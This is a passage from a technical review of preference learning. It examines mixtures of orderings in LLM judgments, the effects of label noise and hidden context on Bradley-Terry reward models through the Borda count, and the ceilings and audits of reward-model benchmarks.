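| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

A 29th fit used human answers to the car dilemmas and gave 2.57. The largest component, with a 59% share, favored saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, favored saving doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. The fit uses only pooled counts, so these components may correspond to groups of people, or the same people may have answered differently on different dilemmas.

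The highest numbers in the table are the least certain. Two of them are close to the limit of five components, so a higher limit might have produced more. When the researchers simulated data with known components, the method recovered five components less accurately than smaller numbers, and it also did poorly when coin tosses dominated. They say the method works well for up to four components, but the simulations they list used one, two, three and five.

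OLMo 3 7B has a single component on half-lives, yet its average shortfall in the transitivity test exceeded the simulated one by nearly 8 percentage points. Gemma 3 12B shows the same mismatch on three tasks. A single component with coin tosses satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it can't account for these violations. Either the mixture model missed some components, the violations have another cause, or the transitivity test rejects some data that one ordering could produce.

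The researchers checked whether the extra components merely fitted noise by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives. They were small or absent on jokes and city populations, although the table shows more than one component for most models on those two tasks.

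The mixture's good predictions show that its extra flexibility captures a real pattern. The researchers compared it only with single-ordering models, so the predictions don't show that the model actually switches between the component orderings.

### Other explanations

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can appear intransitive because a judge compares items on several dimensions, as with the Christmas ornaments. Such a judge can have the same cyclic preferences every time without switching between orderings. The transitivity test would reject a single score here too, so it can't distinguish this judge from one who switches between orderings.

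Win rates can sometimes distinguish random error from a mixture of orderings. Regenwetter and colleagues applied a limit to Tversky's data: the three win rates around a cycle can total at most 200%. This limit also holds for a mixture of Bradley-Terry components, so a higher total would rule out a mixture. The rates in the painkiller example total exactly 200%, so either explanation is possible.

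The other rival explanation is correlated noise, meaning errors that affect several comparisons together. Suppose a model always ranks two cities correctly by population, but places a third above both in 60% of its answers and below both in the other 40%. The third city then beats each of the others 60% of the time, while the larger of those two always beats the smaller. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, as a mixture of two groups with different rankings would, even though only the model's estimate of one city's population varies.

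Something like this seems to happen in the city task. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two components, which had a combined share of 41%, but 41st in its largest component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the different values they see in the car dilemmas. But the statistical model treats both the same way, so the distinction comes from the researchers' knowledge that city populations have correct answers.

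Errors can also be specific to a single pair. A model might misread a particular joke in the same way every time it appears beside another with a similar setup. In the simulated datasets, each answer is an independent draw. Under that assumption, repeating the prompt would make this mistake look like strong evidence of a preference.

The transitivity test therefore gives evidence against one fixed set of scores with independent errors that have the same distribution for every item, but it doesn't show which alternative is correct. Linked answers would be better evidence, as they are for people. A developer could ask a model to make all three choices in a triad within one response and look for cycles. But the model would see its earlier choices and might keep the later ones consistent with them, so an absence of cycles would be only weak evidence that it was following a ranking.

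## What does a reward model learn when its labels fit no single ordering?

Developers often train a reward model without knowing whether its conflicting labels come from random error or from a mixture of orderings. They fit the scores the same way in both cases, but the results differ. Random error mostly shrinks the gaps between scores and preserves their order. With a mixture, the model can give the lower score to whichever of two responses most labellers prefer.

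### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose that random errors reverse each label with probability e. If a share p of labellers prefer A to B, the share of labels that favor A becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

The majority's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the majority still favors the same option as long as e is below 50%. The table shows the resulting share of labels and, in brackets, the score gap a Bradley-Terry model would need to reproduce it.

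| Labellers who prefer A | 10% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (0.41) | 58% (0.32) | 54% (0.16) | 50% (0) |
| 75% (1.10) | 70% (0.85) | 60% (0.41) | 50% (0) |
| 95% (2.94) | 86% (1.82) | 68% (0.75) | 50% (0) |

Large gaps shrink the most, because errors limit how lopsided the labels can be. If 30% of labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference gets only 70% of the labels. Flips at that rate also mean that, when preferences are fairly evenly split, it takes about six times as many labels to identify the majority with the same confidence.

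### Experiments with corrupted labels

Besides the choice blindness experiment, Wu tested how flipped labels affect training. The test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu reversed a randomly chosen share of the labels, trained reward models on the result and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels. The reward models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion.

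DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, where it was still above 61%. At 50%, it dropped to chance. The reward margin, which is the average score gap between the preferred and rejected responses, fell much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

The formula above explains most of this pattern. If a reward model matched the preference rate on every pair, its margin would halve by the time 25% of labels were flipped, because small gaps shrink in proportion to 1 − 2e and larger ones shrink faster. DeBERTa fits this prediction, but Gemma's margin shrank more slowly than predicted. A single pass through the data may have left Gemma's scores too close together even with clean labels.

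Wu concludes that accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, hides the damage. But accuracy holds up partly because the ordering is damaged less than the margin suggests. Halving every score would halve the margin without changing which response a reward model ranks first. The smaller scores would matter in RLHF, where developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point, because halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling that penalty.

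Other results show changes in the ordering itself. When 10% of the training labels were flipped, DeBERTa reversed the choice of the model trained on clean labels on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The flips probably didn't cause all of these reversals, because two models trained on the same clean labels with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

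The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Random flips don't favor longer responses, since they weaken every preference in the data. The correlation probably rose because a reward model needs fewer labels to learn a simple feature such as length than to learn what makes an answer accurate. This effect should disappear with unlimited labels.

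To test the effect on a language model's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, took the response that each reward model scored highest, and scored it with the clean reward model. As the share of flipped labels grew, the selected responses became less of an improvement over random ones. At 50%, they were no better than random, as expected, because the labels then contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores for the selected responses still rose with the number of responses to choose from, but only because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of eight. The test measures agreement with the clean reward model, which has errors of its own, so it doesn't show how much worse people would find the responses.

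Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps (close pairs), and separately on the 30% with the largest (clear pairs). Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward margin, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. This seems to conflict with Brocai and Becker's argument that errors on close pairs do little harm, although they had random errors in mind, not the reversal of every label. Wu suggests that the model learns mostly from close pairs, but this explanation is incomplete. A correct label on a clear pair has little effect on the scores because the model already predicts it, but a reversed label on a clear pair should have a large effect.

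Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, corrupted labels differently. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B to predict preferences on HelpSteer2's seven-level scale, which runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. They replaced some of the labels with a level drawn at random. A random level favors the wrong response as often as the right one, so replacing half of the labels is equivalent to flipping about a quarter of them, if a tie counts as half a win for each response.

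| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent share flipped | RewardBench score | RM-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench both test whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score, and guessing would score about 0.5. As in Wu's experiment, the scores fall slowly until the labels contain no information. Small differences between rows may be due to chance, since the model trained entirely on random labels still scored 0.668 on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

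In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench score was 0.846. They attribute this result to their method, which learns from the data how large a score gap each level represents. A simpler explanation is that moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but cannot reverse a preference. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work with annotators who pick the wrong response.

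### Hidden context and the Borda count

Random flips are independent of everything else about a comparison, but many conflicts between labels come from what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, the instructions they followed or the day of the week.

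"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, or average win rate, when it is fitted to labels that depend on hidden context, such as which annotator gave them. Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal published similar results in 2014 but did not consider hidden context.

The proof starts from the penalty that training minimizes. If a developer raises A's score slightly, the total penalty changes in proportion to the difference between how often the model predicts that A will win and how often A really wins, added up over all of A's opponents. At the minimum, this difference must be zero. With σ for the logistic function and s for the scores, this gives

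σ(s(A) − s(B)) + σ(s(A) − s(C)) + … = P(A over B) + P(A over C) + …

and a matching equation for every other response. Dividing the right-hand side by the number of opponents gives A's Borda count. The fitted scores therefore reproduce each response's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular opponent.

Suppose B has a higher fitted score than A. The model then predicts that B beats any third response more often than A does, and that B beats A more than half the time, so B's predicted total is higher than A's. Each response's predicted total equals its actual total, so B also has the higher Borda count. By the same reasoning, equal scores mean equal Borda counts, so the fitted scores and the Borda counts always give the same order.

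The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared, that labels are unlimited, and that the model can give each response any score. In some cases no best-fitting scores exist. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, for instance, training can always improve the fit by raising that response's score further. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for large scores, and the theorem still holds.

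The theorem also confirms that random flips are the milder problem. Flipping each label with probability e changes a Borda count of b to b(1 − 2e) + e, so the responses stay in the same order for any e below 50%.

### When the fit contradicts the majority

In the painkiller example, the Borda count puts the responses in the order B, A, C. The reward model therefore does the same, although 65% of labellers prefer A to B. The best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C, which give these predictions:

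| Comparison | Labellers | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

Each prediction is about 17 points too low because the model can't represent the cycle. Its ranking contradicts two of the three majorities, while the ranking A, B, C would contradict only one. On new labels from the same people, the reward model would predict 35% of the labels correctly for A and B, 75% for B and C, and 40% for A and C. The average is 50%, no better than guessing, even though every labeller is consistent and the model had unlimited data.

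The fitted reward model can contradict a majority even when the majority preferences form no cycle. Suppose 55% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. A beats both the others, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the majority ranking is A, B, C.

The Borda counts are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. It predicts that B beats A about 63% of the time, but A actually beats B 55% of the time. B's unanimous wins over C raise B's score, which the model must also use to compare B with A.

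A developer who wants a response that most people can accept might choose B deliberately, because every labeller ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. But developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model usually don't know that they are making this choice, and may assume that the top-scoring response is the one most people prefer.

### The learned order depends on which pairs were compared

The Borda theorem requires every pair to be sampled equally often. If labellers in the 55/45 example never compared B with C, the labels would show only that A beats each of them 55% of the time. The fitted scores would then move A into first place and leave B and C tied, even though the labellers' preferences had not changed.

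A few comparisons between B and C are enough to change the result. When that pair gets one eighth as many labels as each of the other two pairs, A and B have equal scores. If it gets any more, B comes first.

In the painkiller example, any of the three responses can come first.

| Pairs that labellers compare | Order the reward model learns |
|---|---|
| All three, equally often | B, A, C |
| A with B, B with C | A, B, C |
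| B with C, C with A | B, C, A |
| C with A, A with B | C, A, B |

With only two pairs, the model fits the labels perfectly, so the developer couldn't tell from the labels that leaving out a different pair would have produced a different order.

Filtering can have the same effect as leaving pairs out. A developer might drop pairs with close votes, hoping to remove noise. In the 55/45 example, that would remove both pairs that include A, and the remaining labels would show only that B beats C.

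Combining votes before training also changes the order. Suppose a developer asks a large panel about each pair in the 55/45 example. B comes first if the developer trains on every individual vote, but if the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first. In the painkiller example, keeping only the majority's choices leaves each response with one win and one loss, so all three get the same score.

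Real reward models also depart from the theorem's other assumptions. A neural network can't score each response independently, since it scores similar responses similarly. And many datasets contain only two responses to each prompt, in which case the Borda count is the share of labellers who prefer a response. The same distortion could still arise across prompts. If some prompts compare long answers with short ones and others compare short answers with refusals, the network combines these comparisons when it learns how much to reward each kind of response. The rewards it learns depend on how often each kind of comparison occurs in the dataset.

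### Strong preferences and weak ones

Labels that record only which response is better also leave out how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and −1 point to each of the other 80%, whose time it wastes. Including it is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of the labels would mark the response without it as better, and the reward model would learn to score that response higher.

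The reward model can rank responses differently from their average value even when the average value agrees with every majority. In another of their examples, response A is worth 10 to 60% of users and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities also prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks B first.

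No other method of learning from these labels can solve the problem in general. Suppose half of users prefer B to A by 3 points and the other half prefer A by 1, so B is better on average. If half instead prefer B by 1 point and the other half prefer A by 3, A is better on average, but the labels split evenly in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need some measure of how strongly people feel, and ratings of strength have their own problems, such as annotators using the scale differently.

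When hidden context acts like ordinary noise, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where each person's departures from the average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for every response. Momentary inattention might meet these conditions, but a taste for short answers doesn't, because it lowers a person's opinion of every long answer at once.

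They also describe the Borda count as a response's average percentile in people's individual rankings. Someone who desperately needs a response can only rank it first, and someone who finds a response abhorrent can only rank it last. This limit is unfair to the low-income students, but it prevents a small group with extreme views from deciding the outcome. The researchers point out that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

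### Mixing helpful and harmless labels

Some labels in HH-RLHF record which response is more helpful, and the rest record which is more harmful. A reward model trained on both has no input showing which kind each label is. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this dataset to study jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and one on both, then counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

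| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful response on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. This shows that mixing two standards can weaken a reward model's resistance to harmful requests. It isn't specific evidence for the Borda theorem, because almost any compromise between the two standards would produce a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%.

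The researchers also had to make the context harder to infer than it was in the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the first combined models could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Conflicting standards do less damage when the prompt shows which one applies, but an annotator's values are harder to infer from a prompt than the purpose of a request is.

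A small simulation tests the theorem more directly. Each option is a number from 0 to 1, and its value to a user is that number if it is below 0.8. Above 0.8, the value is either twice the number or zero, depending on a coin toss hidden from the reward model. Each option's average value equals its number, so the option at 1.0 is better on average than the one at 0.7. But the option at 1.0 has a Borda count of only 0.55, compared with 0.80 for the one at 0.7, because it loses to most other options when the coin toss makes its value zero. The reward model's learned scores closely followed the Borda counts instead of the average values.

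### A reason to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that under the Borda count, voters can benefit from misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore also have an incentive to misreport theirs.

In the 55/45 example, the larger group prefers A, but the reward model ranks B first. If everyone in the larger group claims to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 0.725 to 0.45 while A's stays at 0.55, so the model ranks A first. The group has to misreport only this one of the three comparisons, and it would be enough for about two thirds of its members to do so.

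The smaller group can also misreport its preferences. Its members rank A last, so they would rather have C than A. If they too claim to prefer C to B, C's Borda count rises to 0.725 and C comes first. The reward model then learns to rank C above B, even though every labeller truly prefers B to C.

Other voting rules can be manipulated this way too. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that any rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible options can sometimes be manipulated, unless it relies on chance or lets one voter decide everything. But a manipulator needs a good idea of how other people will vote and which pairs the developer will use. A paid annotator who sees unrelated pairs lacks that knowledge and has little reason to care about the outcome. The risk is greater when a developer trains on votes from the public, because an organized group could coordinate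 its answers.

### Decisive scores on divided pairs

When annotators disagree about a pair, a well-calibrated reward model should give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry models, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every annotator's label. For each test pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher.

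| Annotators' preferences | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the better response | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly call a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverge, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

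The models were almost as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, and on MultiPref they were sometimes slightly more decisive on the diverging pairs. Some preference on a diverging pair is reasonable, since a probability of 0.75 would match the votes if three of four annotators prefer the same response. But the same model should then be much more confident when all four agree.

Training on every label shrank the models' score gaps on every kind of pair, much as randomly flipping labels would. It didn't teach the models to recognize pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by testing whether a small score gap predicts disagreement among annotators. They measured how often a diverging pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one, where guessing would give 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. On MultiPref, two larger public reward models, Skywork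 (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), scored 0.49 and 0.40.

This may be because the features that divide people, such as length, are easy to see. A reward model that has learned a general preference for detail will give very different scores to a long response and a short one. It has no separate output to show that some annotators would choose the short one. The responses probably differ less in pairs that annotators call a tie, which would explain why the models are less decisive there.

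These comparisons involve only 127 agreed and 178 diverging pairs in MultiPref, so small differences between the rows mean little. The models also predicted individual labels correctly only about 65% to 68% of the time, and a model that often mispredicts which response people prefer may also fail to detect when they disagree. But size alone doesn't seem to help, since the two larger public models were no better at detecting disagreement.

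In RLHF, a language model trained on these scores gets about as much reward for an answer that only one group prefers as for one that everyone prefers. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response.

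## What does a score against flawed reference labels mean?

The reference labels used to test reward models and model judges come from people or models that disagree and make mistakes. Even a system that judged every pair correctly would therefore usually score below 100%, by an amount that depends on why the labels conflict.

### Accuracy and rank correlation

The simplest score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the system matches the reference label. Guessing scores 50%. Some benchmarks set a harder task. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models on human prompts that earlier evaluations had not used. The model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing scores about 25%.

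When the system and the reference both rank several outputs, researchers often use Kendall's tau-b. This is the score that Muslimani and colleagues use for reward functions:

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

As before, P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, Q the number they put in opposite orders, X the number tied only in the system's ranking, and Y the number tied only in the reference. Tau-b is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 84% corresponds to a tau-b of 0.68.

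Suppose the reference ranks four outputs A, B, C, D, and the system gives the same order except that it ties B with C. Tau-b is 5/√30, or 0.91. Pairwise accuracy is 83% if the tie counts as wrong and 92% if it counts as half right, so accuracies from two papers may not be comparable.

Neither measure depends on how confident the system was. A reward model gets the same credit for giving the preferred response a 51% chance as for giving it 99%. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance, people choose that response 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but not perfectly with their benchmark accuracy.

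### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues call their version of tau-b the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of what a robot or program did from start to finish. An expert ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by total reward, and the coefficient measures how closely the two rankings agree. In the earlier driving example, the rankings differ only in the order of the parked car and the one that sometimes crashes. The other five pairs are in the same order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

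The coefficient doesn't require a known correct reward function. It also doesn't change when an engineer alters the rewards but keeps the ranking the same, for example by doubling every reward. Engineers also speed up training by adding a bonus for each step toward a promising state and subtracting one for each step away. Over a whole trajectory, these bonuses cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the coefficient stays the same if the trajectories all start from the same state.

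It assumes that the expert's preferences are transitive. If the preferences among three outputs form a cycle, a strict ranking can match at most two of them, so the highest possible coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or one third. Ties don't help, because a ranking that ties two of the outputs matches one preference and contradicts another, which gives 0. An engineer who sees a coefficient of 0.33 might therefore reject a reward function that already has the highest possible coefficient.

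One cycle matters less in a larger set. If ten outputs contain a single cycle of three and the other preferences are consistent, the best ranking contradicts one of the 45 pairs and scores 0.96. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers compared images from four models. The majority preferences formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. When four images contain a cycle, the best ranking contradicts one of the six pairs, so these cycles lower the highest possible accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

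Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The participants chose between reward functions for a game in which a simulated creature searches a small grid for food and water. They picked the better one 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficients.

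The "expert" ranking in this study came from the game's own performance measure, the number of steps without hunger, so it could not contain a cycle. The researchers used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The study shows that the coefficient is useful when the reference is right, but doesn't test what happens when the reference is wrong.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human choices. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of them. The six participants who received the coefficient produced reward functions that led to a successful landing 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

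The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it rests on very few people. In the group without the coefficient, the standard error was also 20 points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward function nearly always worked and the other four nearly always failed, so one more success would have doubled the group's average.

### How high can a score go?

Suppose that two labellers agree on 73% of pairs. If every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently gets it wrong with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

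(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

This gives an e of about 16%, so a system that is always right would match one labeller's choices about 84% of the time. A score of 80% would be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other but still below that 84% ceiling.

Collecting several labels for each pair raises the ceiling. With the same error rate, a perfect system would match the majority of three labellers 93% of the time and the majority of five 97% of the time. Adding more pairs doesn't raise it. LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* use 16,038 crowdsourced labels, partly to reduce the effect of noise in individual labels. That many labels make the average score more precise, but each label is still just as likely to be wrong.

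The 84% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If labellers were always right on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but no system could match more than 73% of one labeller's choices. These are the two extremes, so for any other mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement rate, the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%.

If labellers disagree because they have different values, no label is wrong, and a system scores highest by predicting the majority's choice on every pair. Its accuracy on individual labels then equals the average share of labellers in the majority. A developer can raise the maximum score to 100% by using only the majority's choices as the reference, but a system with a perfect score might still disagree with 40% of labellers on every pair.

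A system that has to follow a ranking may fall short of the average majority share, as it does in the painkiller example:

| Predictor | Accuracy on individual labels | Accuracy on majority labels | Tau-b on majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to contradict itself | 66.7% | 100% | 1 |
| Best ranking (A, B, C) | 60% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Bradley-Terry ranking (B, A, C) | 50% | 33% | −0.33 |

Majorities of 65%, 75% and 60% average 66.7%, but only a predictor that reproduces the cycle can reach that accuracy. The best ranking goes against only the smallest majority. A developer who saw the Bradley-Terry ranking's 50% accuracy might conclude that the reward model had learned nothing, even though it fitted the labels as well as any Bradley-Terry model could.

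A ceiling estimated from a few labels per pair tends to be too high. Five fair coin flips split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, so the larger side averages 68.75% even though the true share is 50%. Zhu and colleagues report an average majority share of 74.1% among their designers and compare it with 62.5% for random votes. The figure for random votes should be 68.75%, which puts the designers' preferences much closer to random than the reported comparison implies.

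The 74.1% ceiling is right for predicting these designers' votes. For other designers, we can estimate the ceiling from the agreement rate. The published splits imply that two designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs, so by the same reasoning as before, the ceiling for predicting a new designer's choice is between about 58% and 69%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines a similar bias in ceilings estimated from small numbers of emotion labels.

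Zhu and colleagues also use 74.1% as a benchmark for automatic judges. Nine existing systems agreed with the designers' majority on 50% to 54% of pairs, and the researchers' own small model agreed on 61%. But these scores are measured against majority labels, so a judge that always predicted the panel's majority would score 100%, not 74.1%.

### When wrong labels change the winner

Errors in the reference labels do the least harm when they are equally likely on every pair and unrelated to the system's own errors. If a share e of labels is wrong, each system's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, just as a majority's lead is under random flips. With 16% of labels wrong, systems with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score about 77% and 70%. The better system still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 7, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many pairs.

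The ranking of two systems can change if some pairs have more wrong labels than others. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 40% wrong. System K picks the better response on 98% of the easy pairs and 70% of the hard ones, and System L on 90% and 80%. L is right slightly more often overall (85% compared with 84%), but K scores 74% against these labels and L only 71%, because the wrong labels on the hard pairs cancel most of L's advantage there.

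A system that is right on every pair would still score highest. Muslimani and colleagues prove a version of this for Soft-TAC, a smoothed form of their coefficient that developers can use to train reward models. Random label flips don't change which reward function is best, even if some pairs are flipped more often than others, as long as each pair's chance of being flipped is below 50%. The proof doesn't cover cyclic preferences or the order of imperfect systems such as K and L.

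A bias shared by the system and the labels can cause much larger reversals. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong because the judge that supplied them favored long responses. Systems M and N both match 90% of the correct labels. On the mislabelled pairs, M picks the better response 90% of the time, but N also favors long responses, so it picks the better one only 20% of the time. M's true accuracy is 90% and N's is 76%, yet against these labels M scores 74% and N scores 88%.

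In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues warn of this problem in RewardBench. GPT-4 chose the better response for some of its harder chat prompts, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. They also note that the preferred answers to math prompts put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could score well by learning to prefer the box. They don't measure whether either flaw changed how any models ranked.

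Developers can look for shared bias by having different judges label the same responses. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), three language models relabelled 2,400 legal answers that another model had already judged. With their judgments, 91.7% of the preference labels stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. This is good evidence that the labels don't depend on one judge's quirks, but it can't rule out a bias that all four judges share.

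*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) takes its labels from scores that Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini gave to research reports, and it acknowledges the risk of circularity. It responds that only one of the 19 systems it tests helped produce the labels, and that reward models with no architecture or training data in common with the judges ranked consistently across subsets. The two judges can still share a preference, though, and even a slight bias could decide the label because the benchmark leaves out pairs with scores more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale.

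### Audits of reward-model benchmarks

The largest recent audit covers four preference benchmarks and three factual ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They estimated each model's overall ability and checked which models matched the reference answer on each question. Stronger models should match a correct reference answer more often than weaker models do, so a reference answer that they match less often may be wrong.

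Land and Bikel looked for such questions by fitting two curves to the answers. One assumes that a model of unlimited ability would always match the reference, and the other that it never would. They flagged a question if the second fitted better. The totals below combine their results for each benchmark's subsets and exclude questions they removed before fitting, mostly because all the generative models had given the same answer.

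| Benchmark | Questions analyzed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 (4%) |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 (10%) |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 (7%) |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 (9%) |
| Three factual benchmarks | 6,322 | 32 (0.5%) |

GPT-5.4 then reviewed arguments from other models for and against the reference answers. It judged 81% of the flagged questions and 3% of the others to be mislabelled or a matter of taste. For one mislabelled question, about business etiquette in Japan, the reference answer is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

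Land and Bikel found three common causes of flawed reference labels. Some benchmarks use mechanical rules, such as marking a response as better because it meets a formatting requirement. Others copy errors from older datasets, and some questions have no single best answer.

The method depends on strong models being right. If they share a bias, it will flag correct labels. In the hardest chat subset of RM-Bench, where it flagged 32% of the questions, the preferred response is short and the rejected one is detailed but contains a deliberate factual error. Land and Bikel suggest that the short response's lack of detail can outweigh the error. Strong models may instead be too biased toward detail, which this benchmark was designed to test. GPT-5.4 may share this bias, so its verdicts don't settle which explanation is right. Land and Bikel recommend reviewing the flagged questions rather than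 treating them as confirmed errors.

Land and Bikel also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as suspect on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. If those rates applied to all the flagged questions in RewardBench 2, the difference would add about four points to the model's score. The model may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not examine its training data to find out.

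An earlier human check found far fewer errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took the 50 RewardBench questions that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students labelled each one, and their majority choice matched the reference on 98%. This is reassuring, because wrong labels should be especially common among such questions. But weaker reward models also miss many hard questions with correct labels, which would lower the share of wrong labels in the sample.

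Audits of human labels face a similar problem when they use a model to decide which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited HH-RLHF, including the 8,552 test pairs that Wu used. It looked for labels that conflicted with those on similar prompts, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the conflicting records. Well-trained language models disagreed with 73% to 83% of the test labels that the audit identified as errors. This supports the audit, but the models may simply share Gemini's preferences.

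Repairing or removing suspect training labels raised accuracy by about half a point on the test set and by more than three points on the test pairs whose labels the audit had reversed. The larger gain is weaker evidence of improvement, because similar methods chose which labels to change in the training and test data.

### Removing divided items

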